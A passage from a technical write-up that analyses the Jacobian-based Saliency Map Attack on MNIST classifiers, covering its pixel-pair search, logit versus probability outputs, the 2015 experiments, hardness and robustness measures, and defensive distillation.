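where the brackets mean rounding down. For their main experiments Papernot and colleagues chose 14.5%, which gives 56.84, or 56 iterations. The attack can therefore change at most 112 pixels, and 112 out of 784 is 14.29%. A 113th pixel would still be within 14.5%, but the attack changes pixels two at a time. For the same reason, the smallest distortion they report in a set of 90 adversarial digits is 0.26%, or two pixels out of 784.

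This formula also keeps the attack within the distortion limit when $\theta$ is below 1, because each iteration still changes at most two new pixels. With smaller steps, the attack may run out of iterations before the pixels reach full intensity. A survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives a general version of the formula that divides by $1/\theta$, rounded up. With steps of 0.1, this would allow only 5 iterations, although smaller steps usually require more.

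Two details of the algorithm can waste changes. First, the scores don't account for how far a pixel can still move, so a nearly white pixel can outrank a black one that would increase the target class's output more. Second, the pseudocode includes fully white pixels in the initial search domain, and choosing one uses up one of the iteration's two picks without changing the image. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) excludes these pixels from the start, and one of its reweighted maps also accounts for how far each pixel can still move. The problem is probably mild on MNIST, where most pixels are black and can move through the full range.

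Second, the search is greedy. At each iteration the attacker takes the pair that looks best at the current image and never undoes the choice. A pixel chosen in the first iteration stays white even if its derivative later changes sign, because it has left the search domain. The attacker also changes both pixels in the final pair, even when one might have been enough. A successful run may therefore include unnecessary changes. An attacker could look for them at the end by restoring each changed pixel in turn and checking whether the network still outputs the target class, but JSMA has no such step.

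### Logits or probabilities

The saliency maps work with either the probabilities or the logits as outputs, but the two choices lead to quite different attacks. The probabilities always sum to 1. If increasing a pixel raises one of them, the others must fall by the same amount in total, so for every feature $i$

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The softmax function's own derivatives lead to the same result. The derivative of probability $j$ with respect to logit $k$ is $F_j(1 - F_j)$ if $j = k$ and $-F_j F_k$ otherwise. Adding these up over all $j$ gives

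$$F_k - F_k \sum_j F_j = F_k - F_k = 0$$

*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) proves this identity and uses the chain rule to extend it back to the inputs.

When the attacker uses probabilities, therefore, $b_i = -a_i$, so the two conditions in the saliency map become one. The score is then $a_i^2$, the squared derivative of the target's probability. For a pair, the score is $(a_p + a_q)^2$, with $a_p + a_q$ positive. The two pixels with the largest target derivatives score highest, so the attacker can find the best pair without examining them all.

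The main argument for pairs therefore applies only to logits. Wiyatno and Xu define the map on probabilities, yet say that single pixels often fail the second condition because of the summed gradient of the other classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* repeats this argument. With probabilities, however, a pixel can fail the second condition only if it also fails the first. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, also explain the two conditions as separate filters. The example with derivatives of 5 and 0.1 could not come from probabilities, because those numbers do not sum to zero.

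Papernot and colleagues write their formulas with $F$, but in the experiments on digits they used the last layer before the softmax, which has one neuron for each digit. They knew that the outputs of this layer do not sum to a constant, and gave this as the reason for keeping both conditions. (When they later attacked defensively distilled networks they used the probabilities, as Carlini and Wagner confirmed with them.)

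Their reason for avoiding the probabilities was that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. The derivative of the target's probability in terms of the logits helps to test this explanation. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a paper on visual explanations of image classifiers, gives it in this form:

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t\left[\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

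For the example digits in the JSMA paper, the network gave the correct class a probability of about 0.99 and the others less than one in a million. The factor $F_t$ therefore makes the derivative tiny, but it is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect their order. A tiny derivative causes trouble only if the computer rounds it to zero, and the 32-bit numbers used in the paper can represent values down to about $10^{-38}$. Rounding does make the probability version fail on defensively distilled networks, but on an ordinary network extreme values alone are a weak argument for using logits.

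The term in brackets is also closer to what the attacker needs. When the network is confident, the probability of the current class is near 1 and the others are near 0, so the sum reduces to the derivative of the current class's logit. The brackets then give the rate at which the target's logit catches up with the current class's. If a third class becomes likely during the attack, its weight in the sum increases.

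With logits, by contrast, a pixel can meet both conditions and still make the target less likely, as Combey and colleagues point out. Consider three classes, in which the current class has a probability of 0.9 and the target and the third class have 0.05 each. Suppose that increasing a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1, raises the current class's logit at a rate of 3 and lowers the third class's logit at a rate of 4. The sum for the other classes is 3 − 4 = −1, so the pixel qualifies. The derivative of the target's probability is

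$$0.05 \times \left[1 - (0.05 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 4)\right] \approx -0.08$$

The target falls further behind, because the score credits the attacker with lowering a class that was never a serious rival.

Logits also contain information that has no effect on the network's behaviour. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which corresponds to one of the softmax lemmas in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020). Take a network with ten classes and a pixel with a target derivative of 1 and a sum of −3 for the other nine classes. The pixel's score is 3. Suppose the same extra weights are added to every class in the last layer, so that all ten logits rise by an additional 0.5 per unit of this pixel. The network still gives the same probabilities for every image, but the target derivative is now 1.5 and the sum for the others is −3 + 9 × 0.5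 = 1.5, so the pixel no longer qualifies. JSMA can therefore choose different pixels, and change a different number of features, for two networks that behave identically.

Measurements do not settle the choice as clearly. Carlini and Wagner and Wiyatno and Xu compared both versions on the easiest target class for each image. The average numbers of changes were:

| Test | Dataset | Probabilities | Logits |
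|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 17 | 20 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 20 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

In both tests, the attack needed fewer changes on MNIST when it used probabilities rather than logits, but the results conflicted on CIFAR-10. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner found a wider gap on CIFAR-10, with 110 changes for probabilities and 58 for logits. The MNIST networks had the same architecture in both tests, and the results for probabilities were nearly the same, but those for logits differed by a factor of 2.6. Wiyatno and Xu had trained their networks on the output probabilities of earlier ones, which may partly explain the difference, as may differences in the attack code.

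### The cost of searching pairs

A set of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, and the attacker must rescore them at every iteration because the Jacobian changes. The search domain shrinks by two pixels each time, so a full run of 56 iterations scores about 15 million pairs. Each score takes only two additions and a multiplication once the attacker has $a_i$ and $b_i$ for every pixel.

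The attack ran quickly on small images. Papernot and colleagues crafted each sample in less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor, and building the saliency maps was the slowest step. Combey and colleagues report that the CleverHans version produced nine adversarial digits in two seconds on a laptop.

The number of pairs to score grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has about 3.9 times as many features as an MNIST digit but 15 times as many pairs, 4.7 million in all. Carlini and Wagner used ImageNet images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 features, which make about 36 billion pairs. They put the work at $2^{36}$ for each step and counted JSMA as failing on ImageNet for this reason. Papernot and colleagues mention that an attacker could also score larger groups, but even on MNIST there are 80 million groups of three.

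Much of this computation goes into checking every pair. With probabilities, the attacker can find the best pair by going through the list of target derivatives once and keeping the two largest. With logits, the attacker can only rule out some pixels before forming pairs. If two other pixels both have a higher $a_i$ and a lower $b_i$ than a given pixel, that pixel cannot belong to the best pair, because swapping it for one of the two would improve both sums. The time saved depends on the image, and in the worst case no pixels can be ruled out.

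## The test on handwritten digits and the hardness of a class pair

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, a 1990s network design for reading handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local shapes, followed by a layer of 500 neurons and a softmax output. After 200 passes through the MNIST training digits, it labelled 99.41% of the test digits correctly, close to the best results of the time.

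### Success rate and average distortion

The researchers took 10,000 digits each from the training, validation and test sets. They tried to make the network misclassify every digit as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could turn at most 112 pixels white, and it succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. The success rate was 97.05% on both the training digits and the test digits, so having trained on a digit gave the network no protection.

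Papernot and colleagues chose the limit after finding that a higher one barely raised the success rate. In a smaller trial, with one digit from each class and no limit, the attack succeeded for all 90 combinations of source and target class. The hardest required changing 108 pixels, or 13.78% of the image.

The average of 4.02% leaves out the failed attempts. Including them raises it to 4.44%, because a failed attempt changes as many pixels as the limit allows. But only 2.9% of attempts failed, so each failure would have to change about 18% of the pixels, more than the limit, to raise the average that much. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, but its effect on the main result is small.

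Averaging distortion over only the successful attempts can also make a weaker attack appear to need fewer changes. When the researchers lowered pixel intensities instead of raising them, in 9,000 attempts, the success rate fell to 64.7% and the average distortion fell to 3.62%. The digits that would have needed many changes probably ended up among the failures, which the average excludes. The researchers suggest that lowering intensities succeeds less often because it removes information that the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler reason may also contribute, which is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attacker has few pixels to lower.

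### Whether people could still read the digits

An adversarial digit is of little interest if people misread it too. Papernot and colleagues therefore showed original or altered images to 349 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

A group of 74 people saw 222 unaltered digits and named 95.3% of them correctly. Another 184 people saw 1,707 images with varying distortion. They named 90% correctly where the distortion was below 14.29%, and 71% where it was higher. In a third test, 203 people saw 5,355 images in which the attack had changed pixels by different amounts. Changes of up to 0.7 in either direction made almost no difference, while full changes of 1 lowered the share of correct answers to about 90%. (The three groups add up to 461, so some people must have taken part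 more than once.)

The study could not have located a threshold, although the paper calls 14.29% one. The images were sorted into five ranges of distortion, and the highest range ran from 14.29% to 100%. The 14.29% boundary is 112 of 784 pixels, the most the attack could change in the main experiment. People read the digits less well somewhere above that limit, but the decline could start at 15% or at 40%.

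Papernot and colleagues also write that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", which goes beyond what they asked. Someone can notice white speckles all over a 3 and still call it a 3. A simple calculation could also pick out the altered images, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in adversarial samples than in originals.

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, describe 14.2% distortion as the point beyond which people will probably misclassify an image, although people in the original study still got 71% right beyond that point. They also apply this threshold to an L2 attack, which changes every pixel at least slightly, by counting only pixels that changed by more than a chosen amount. The 2015 participants, however, had judged images in which a limited number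 of pixels were turned fully white.

### Which digits were hard to change

The failures were not spread evenly. Papernot and colleagues sorted the 90,000 attempts on test digits by source and target class, and some digits stood out:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| To leave (as source) | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
| To reach (as target) | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

Pairs with low success rates also tended to need the most distortion when the attack succeeded, and target 1 had both the lowest success rate and the highest distortion.

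To find out why, the researchers followed the class probabilities during the attacks. Difficult pairs required more pixel changes before the image left its source class, but the number of further changes needed to reach the target was about the same for all pairs. The researchers connect this difference with the network's greater confidence in some source classes. But confidence in the source can't be the whole explanation, because the same 0 is easier to turn into an 8 than into a 1. JSMA selects pixels based on the target from the first iteration, so the number of changes needed to leave the source class also depends on the target.

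Another possible explanation is that the attack can only raise pixel values. It can add strokes to a 1 but can't erase the strokes of an 8. Digits with little ink should then be easy to change into other digits and hard to produce from them, which roughly matches the table. The researchers also ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each target, and the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits, so the attack does sometimes draw its target. Success rates by class for the version that lowers pixel values would have tested this explanation well, but the paper gives only the overall rate.

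A later experiment counts against it. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, ran a Jacobian-based attack on MNIST with a different network. They too turned pixels fully white, and allowed changes to 15% of the pixels. The 0, an easy target in 2015, was the hardest target here, with an average success rate of 0.8%. The attack turned a 9 into a 7 in 94.4% of attempts but a 7 into a 9 in only 20.8%, even though the second change mainly means adding ink.

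The success rates that Wei and colleagues report are also much lower, averaging about 26% over all 90 pairs, compared with 97% in 2015. They describe both the single-pixel rule and the pair rule, but their worked example changes one pixel per step. If they used the stricter single-pixel rule throughout, that would explain part of the gap.

Some of the 2015 pattern held up. The digits 1 and 9 were again easy to leave, and 8 was easy to reach. When Wei and colleagues varied the training, 1 remained the easiest digit to leave, or among the easiest, but the easiest targets changed. They were 2, 3 and 8 after 10 passes through the training data, and 2, 4 and 5 after 30. Halving or doubling the number of features in the network's layers also changed the order.

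The hardness of a class pair also depends on the attack. Using JSMA, Wei and colleagues turned 97% of 0s into 2s when 2 was the target, but only 15% into 5s when 5 was. With the untargeted fast gradient sign method, 69% of the 0s became 5s and only 7% became 2s. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because an untargeted attack doesn't try for each class separately, but the order of the two classes is reversed.

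Attacks that change a single pixel show the same dependence on the network. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), such attacks on one network easily moved images from class 5 to class 3 but hardly ever to class 8. Class 2 was hard to reach in one of the three network designs compared, class 9 in another and class 8 in the third. A table of easy and hard pairs therefore describes one trained network under one attack, and a defender would have to make a new table after retraining.

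### The hardness measure

Success rate and average distortion give two numbers for each class pair, and ranking the pairs requires one. Papernot and colleagues combine them in a measure they call hardness. For source class $s$ and target class $t$,

$$H(s,t) = \int_{\tau} \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)$ is the average distortion of the successful samples at that rate. The researchers vary the success rate by running the attack with a series of limits on distortion. A higher limit lets more attempts succeed and raises the average distortion, because the additional successes need more changes. $H$ is the area under the curve of average distortion plotted against success rate.

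Let $\tau_k$ be the success rate at the $k$-th of $K$ limits, and $\varepsilon_k$ the average distortion there. The trapezoidal rule then approximates the area:

$$H(s,t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_{k+1}}{2}\,(\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k)$$

Each term is the gain in success rate from one limit to the next, multiplied by the average height of the curve over that interval. Papernot and colleagues used nine limits, ranging from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. The lowest allows two changed pixels and the highest 300. They made 9,000 attempts at each limit, or about 100 per class pair.

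If every attempt eventually succeeds, $H$ has a simple interpretation. The limit only decides when JSMA gives up, so a given sample always succeeds after the same number of changes. Line up the samples of a class pair from the easiest, at position 0, to the hardest, at position 1, and let $d(u)$ be the distortion needed by the sample at position $u$. The average over the successes is then

$$\varepsilon(\tau) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} d(u)\,du$$

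Integrating this over $\tau$ and swapping the order of integration gives

$$H = \int_0^1 d(u)\,\ln\frac{1}{u}\,du$$

The weights $\ln(1/u)$ average to 1, so $H$ is a weighted average of the distortions. With the samples ordered from easiest to hardest, the weight is 2.3 one tenth of the way along, 0.69 at the middle and 0.11 at nine tenths. Despite its name, hardness depends mostly on the easy samples and very little on the hardest, because an easy sample counts towards the average at nearly every success rate, while a hard one counts only at the highest rates.

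### When many attempts fail

A bigger problem arises when the success rate never gets near 100%. Take two class pairs with invented results for three limits:

| | Low limit | Middle limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, success rate | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Pair A, average distortion | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Pair B, success rate | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Pair B, average distortion | 1% | 4% | 9% |

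Pair B is plainly harder. The attack succeeds less often at every limit, and its successes need at least as many changes. For pair A the formula gives

$$0.4 \times \frac{1+3}{2} + 0.4 \times \frac{3+5}{2} = 2.4$$

and for pair B

$$0.1 \times \frac{1+4}{2} + 0.15 \times \frac{4+9}{2} \approx 1.2$$

Pair B is harder to attack, but its hardness score is half that of the other pair. The area is measured only up to the highest success rate the attack reaches, so the 70% of attempts that fail in pair B add nothing to its score. A class pair on which the attack never succeeds would score zero, the same as a pair that needs no changes.

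The same reversal occurs with real measurements. Wei and colleagues turned only 0.1% of the 1s into 0s, or one image out of 1,135. Since distortion was at most 15%, the area for this pair can't exceed 0.001 × 15, or 0.015. They turned 97% of the 1s into 8s. Even if changing one pixel (0.13% of the image) had always been enough, the area for that pair would be about 0.12. By this formula, turning a 1 into an 8 is at least eight times as hard as turning it into a 0.

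The error probably had little effect in the 2015 experiment, because nearly all attempts succeeded. Papernot and colleagues note that the hardness values followed much the same pattern as the average distortions. The error would be largest for the class pairs with the most failures, such as those with target 1, and these pairs should have the highest hardness values.

One possible correction is to divide the area by the range of success rates it covers. Pair A then scores 2.4 / 0.8 = 3.0 and pair B scores 1.2 / 0.25 = 4.8. This puts the pairs in the right order but still leaves out the failures. Another correction is to count each failure as if it had needed the full limit, as Wei and colleagues seem to do in their average. They report 15% distortion for turning a 1 into a 0 and 2.9% for turning it into an 8. The size of the gap now depends on the limit, but the order is right.

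Papernot and colleagues introduce hardness as a way of measuring the distance between two classes, but unlike an ordinary distance, it can depend on the direction. Turning a 9 into a 7 can be far easier than turning a 7 into a 9.

### Predicting hardness before an attack

Computing $H$ takes thousands of attacks, and the result applies to classes rather than to single images. Papernot and colleagues wanted a quicker measure that would let a defender spot vulnerable inputs in advance. They tried several complicated formulas, including some based on second derivatives, before settling on a simple one that they call the adversarial distance:

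$$A(X,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[S(X,t)_i > 0\right]$$

$M$ is the number of features, and $S(X,t)_i$ is the score of feature $i$ in the first adversarial saliency map, computed before the attack changes anything. The bracket is 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. If 196 of 784 pixels have a positive score, the share is 0.25 and the adversarial distance is 0.75. A value near 1 means that few pixels are useful to the attacker, so it should be hard to make the network classify the sample as $t$.

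The paper describes $A$ as the normalised number of non-zero entries in the map, which would be 0.25 in this example, but its formula subtracts that share from 1. Only the formula fits the paper's statement that values near 1 mean a harder sample. For the experiment, the researchers counted pairs of pixels rather than single pixels, in line with the attack's pair rule.

The evidence for the prediction is weak. Papernot and colleagues averaged $A$ over 1,000 samples for each class pair, displayed the averages as a grid of shaded squares next to a similar grid for $H$, and judged that the two looked alike. They reported no correlation or error rate, and they did not check whether $A$ identifies the more vulnerable of two images from the same class, which is what a defender would need. Both grids also come from the same network and the same kind of saliency map.

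Errors are to be expected because $A$ does not measure how far ahead the source class is. Suppose someone adds 10 to the source class's logit for every input. The target's logit must now gain an extra 10 on the source's before the label changes, but $A$ computed from the logits stays the same because adding a constant doesn't change any derivative. $A$ also gives equal weight to a pixel with a strong effect and one whose score is barely above zero.

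On the other hand, $A$ doesn't need a loss function, which Stutz likes about it in a reading note on the paper. This is an advantage because the loss gradient almost disappears when a network is very confident, while the signs of the logits' derivatives remain informative.

A more recent predictor, the logit margin, uses the information that $A$ leaves out. It is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) proves that the margin is reliable for finding vulnerable samples exactly when the network is "margin-consistent", which roughly means that ranking inputs by their margin gives the same order as ranking them by their true distance to the nearest class boundary. In experiments, the margin flagged vulnerable samples well on networks that came close to this condition.

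DeepFool estimates the distance to a boundary by dividing the lead by the length of its gradient, which helps to compare the two predictors. The logit margin uses only the lead, which works if the gradients have similar lengths for all inputs. Adversarial distance ignores the lead and uses little more than the signs of the derivatives. The 2024 work also concentrates on networks that already have some robustness, because every input in a fragile network is close to a boundary, so there is little to rank.

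Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict vulnerable target classes from the data's geometry. Their best method starts from a data point, moves to its nearest neighbours, then to theirs, and counts the steps until it reaches another class. The classes reached in the fewest steps should be the most likely wrong answers. They tested the predictions against the fast gradient sign method and reported accuracies of 99.9% and 94.4% for two CIFAR-10 networks, but only 55.3% for MNIST. The method worked best when it predicted four classes. If errors were spread evenly over ten classes, four picked at random would cover about 40% of them, so the MNIST result is not much better than guessing. They found that nearly every class was a possible target on their MNIST network, which left little pattern to predict.

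Scores for whole networks have had similar problems. ROBY, for example, measures how tightly each class clusters inside the network and how far apart the classes are, and a low value is meant to indicate high accuracy under attack. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a rival score, compared ROBY with the results of actual attacks on several datasets and found that ROBY's accuracy was limited.

### A robustness score for a whole network

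Papernot and colleagues also turn adversarial distance into a single score for a network $F$:

$$R(F) = \min_{(X,t)} A(X,t)$$

The robustness $R(F)$ of a network is the smallest adversarial distance over all samples and targets. The researchers suggest that the training set would give a good approximation, but they don't report $R(F)$ for any network. The score would be the lowest of 540,000 values for the 60,000 training digits with nine targets each. A single odd image could determine it, and adding more images could lower it but never raise it. The researchers mention that an average could replace the minimum and leave the choice to later work.

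Burkard and Lagesse provide some evidence on that choice, although they measure something different. They repeat the claim that the 2015 prediction works well but don't test it. They then redefine adversarial distance as the L2 distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs to turn one class into another. For each digit they chose one representative image from a sample of 100, and attacked every class pair on 100 LeNet networks trained with the same settings. The average distance over all pairs was 2.28 and the smallest was 1.21. Across the 100 networks, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the average, or about 1% of its value, and 0.1 for the smallest distance, or about 8%.

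A score based on the minimum would therefore vary noticeably between networks that differ only by chance in training. The average was steady enough to show the effect of design choices. Randomly switching off half of the input pixels during training raised the average to 2.63, while moving the convolutional filters two pixels at a time instead of one lowered it to 1.60. Papernot and his colleagues also used an average to score networks in their paper on defensive distillation, but they averaged the number of features an attack had to change.

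## Robustness as the average minimum number of changed features

The minimum perturbation of a sample is the smallest change that makes a network give it a different label. In the defensive distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues draw it as a disc centred on the sample, with the closest adversarial sample on the edge. Every input inside the disc gets the same label as the sample. They call the disc's radius the "hardness metric", and define a network's robustness as the average radius:

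$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\delta}\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)\}, \qquad \rho(F) = \mathbb{E}_x[\Delta(x)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the kind of inputs the network is meant to classify. The formula works with any distance, and Papernot and colleagues used the number of changed features, or L0 distance, in their experiments. In a plot with two features, the inputs within an L0 distance of 1 form a cross rather than a disc, made up of the horizontal and vertical lines through the sample. A distance of 2 covers the whole plot.

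### Where the definition comes from

Papernot and colleagues extended a definition from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), who averaged the smallest L2 change that flips the label of a two-class classifier in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Fawzi and colleagues credit a close variant to Szegedy and colleagues, who measured the change needed to make the classifier wrong. The two definitions differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, which count as zero under the Szegedy definition and so lower the average.

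Fawzi and colleagues use a small example to separate robustness from accuracy. Each image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ if the line is vertical and darker by $a$ if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, without detecting the line's direction. For an image with $d$ pixels, its minimum L2 perturbation is $\sqrt{d}\,a$, which is only 0.05 with 25 pixels and $a = 0.01$. An attacker who minimizes the number of changed pixels needs to change only one, by a little over 0.25. Conversely, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but cannot tell the classes apart.

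The average minimum perturbation is easy to confuse with the two measures from the JSMA paper, partly because two of the three go by the name of hardness:

| Measure | What it describes | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum perturbation | One sample | Find the fewest changes that alter its label |
| Average minimum perturbation | A network | Average the minimum perturbation over many samples |
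| Class-pair hardness, $H(s,t)$ | A source and a target class | Attack many samples under several limits on distortion |
| Adversarial distance, $A(X,t)$ | One sample and one target | Count positive scores in the first saliency map, with no attack |

Class-pair hardness and adversarial distance both specify a target class. The average minimum perturbation does not.

### Which wrong class?

The formula accepts any label other than the current one, but the sentence introducing it describes $\Delta$ as the minimum perturbation needed to misclassify a sample "in each of the other classes". The two descriptions are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with more classes the quoted wording could mean several things.

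Take an invented sample in a four-class problem. An attacker needs at least 8 changes to reach one wrong class, 20 to reach another and 41 to reach the last:

| Summary | Changes | What it says about a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 8 | No target is reachable with fewer than 8 changes |
| Mean | 23 | A randomly chosen target takes 23 changes on average |
| Maximum | 41 | Every target is reachable with 41 changes |

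The minimum is a valid guarantee against targeted attacks, but it can be very weak, since it would still be 8 whether the other two classes needed 9 changes or 500. The mean does not describe any single target, since 23 changes are enough for two of the classes and far too few for the third.

The summaries can also rank networks differently. Suppose the same sample needs 10, 11 and 12 changes on another network. This network is more robust by the minimum, with 10 changes against 8. But it is usually much easier to attack when the attacker wants a particular wrong class, because the mean is 11 instead of 23 and the maximum is 12 instead of 41. A defender who wants to know how well a network resists a chosen wrong class needs the number for that class.

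The gap is just as wide in real measurements. On an ordinary MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels for the easiest target, 16 for a random one and 33 for the hardest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it changed 48 pixels to reach any wrong class, 410 to reach a random target and 5,200 to reach the least likely class.

Papernot and colleagues almost certainly reported the minimum over targets. They say they considered all nine wrong classes for each sample, and the formula for their experiments takes a minimum. Their undefended MNIST network scored 1.55%, or about 12 pixels, whereas JSMA changed about 32 pixels on average across all targets on the earlier LeNet network. Later authors also read the definition this way. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) express robustness explicitly as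 a minimum over target labels, although they target only the label with the second-highest score to save time. In *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, Mandal and Guo (2023) reuse the formula and describe it as the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The robustness score is therefore untargeted, even though Papernot and colleagues set out to study source/target misclassification.

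Targeted JSMA can also miss the untargeted minimum. Suppose it is used to turn a 1 into a 4, and the network's output switches to 7 after 14 changes and to 4 after 30. The 7 counts under the formula, but the targeted attack continues until the output is 4, so the recorded count is 30. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) avoids this by using the target only to guide the search and accepting any misclassification along the way.

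### What the average hides

Averaging over samples loses information too. If every sample needs 20 changes on one network, while on another half the samples need 2 and half need 38, both networks average 20. But an attacker who can change only 10 features will fail on every sample of the first network and succeed on half the samples of the second.

Bastani and colleagues deal with this by setting a threshold and reporting two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of samples with a minimum perturbation at or below the threshold. Adversarial severity is the average minimum perturbation among those samples, so a lower severity is worse. With a threshold of 10, the even network has a frequency of zero, and the uneven one has a frequency of 50% and a severity of 2. Bastani and colleagues used the L∞ distance, but the same definitions work for a count of changed features. They consider frequency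 the more important number, and they ignore distances above the threshold because those samples are already robust enough.

Another option is to average the reciprocals of the distances, which gives small distances the most weight. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) does this with a score called attackability, which is essentially 1 divided by the minimum perturbation. The even network would score 0.05 and the uneven one about 0.26. The paper also defines a version for each target class and reports the median and 95th percentile as well as the average.

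A curve keeps more of the information than any of these numbers. For each number of changes $k$, it shows the share of samples whose label survives every possible change to $k$ features. A sample with a minimum perturbation of 8 survives for $k$ from 0 to 7, so it adds 8 to the total, and the average minimum perturbation is the sum of the whole curve:

$$\rho(F) = \sum_{k \geq 0} P(\Delta(x) > k)$$

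Researchers often plot a similar curve of accuracy against the size of the change, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes as more informative than an attack's success rate at a single size limit. The curve starts lower for a network that makes more errors before any attack, so the paper warns that the area under it isn't a fair way to compare networks with different initial accuracy.

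### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues used the average minimum perturbation to evaluate a defence of their own. They adapted it from distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced as a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. Both methods add a temperature, $T$, to the softmax function:

$$F(x)_t = \frac{e^{Z(x)_t/T}}{\sum_k e^{Z(x)_k/T}}$$

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at a temperature of 20.

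Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on every training image, still at that temperature, and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture and temperature, using these probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new inputs.

The recorded probabilities contain information that an ordinary label leaves out. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for class 7 and 0.4 for class 1, from which the second network can learn that the image resembles both digits. Training on an ordinary label would push it towards complete certainty. Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother network, meaning its output changes less around each training image.

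They also point out a difficulty with this explanation. The training loss is lowest when the second network's probabilities exactly match the first's, so ideal training would reproduce the first network. Any benefit must come from real training being imperfect and using a limited number of images.

### Why a higher temperature shrinks the Jacobian

Papernot and colleagues give a second argument, based on the derivatives that JSMA uses. Applying the quotient rule to the softmax gives the same derivative of the target's probability as before, with two differences. The probabilities are now those at temperature $T$, and there is an extra factor of $1/T$ because the softmax divides every logit by $T$:

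$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = \frac{F_t}{T}\sum_k F_k\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

They conclude from this that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller, both because of the factor of $1/T$ and because the logits are divided by $T$ before the exponential.

Dividing the logits by the temperature can have the opposite effect. With two classes, the derivative is the difference between the logits' slopes multiplied by $F_t F_s / T$, where $s$ is the current class. If the current class leads by 2, this multiplier falls from 0.105 at a temperature of 1 to 0.012 at a temperature of 20. If it leads by 20, the multiplier rises from about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.01, because the higher temperature makes a very confident network less certain. The conclusion holds for any fixed logits once the temperature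 is high enough, but not for every increase in temperature.

There is a bigger gap in the last step of the defence, when the temperature returns to 1 and the factor of $1/T$ disappears. Papernot and colleagues argue that the weights already encode the lower sensitivity by then, and that changing the temperature does not affect the weights. They add that the order of the classes stays the same, and that "further formal analysis is needed".

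But dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, which weakens the argument. A network with fixed weights therefore gives each input the same label at every temperature, so each sample's minimum perturbation also stays the same. The Jacobian can shrink by many orders of magnitude without moving the boundary between the classes. If distillation makes a network more robust, it must do so by producing different weights.

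Carlini and Wagner explain that a network trained with its logits divided by $T$ learns weights that make those logits about $T$ times larger, because training favors outputs that match the labels. They measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the network no longer scales these large logits down.

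Suppose the current class's logit is 5 higher than the target's, and an attacker can reduce this lead by 2 for every unit of change. The attacker then needs 2.5 units. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the lead to 500 and the reduction per unit to 200, so the attacker still needs 2.5 units. But the target's probability falls from about 0.7% to about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the derivatives that JSMA needs.

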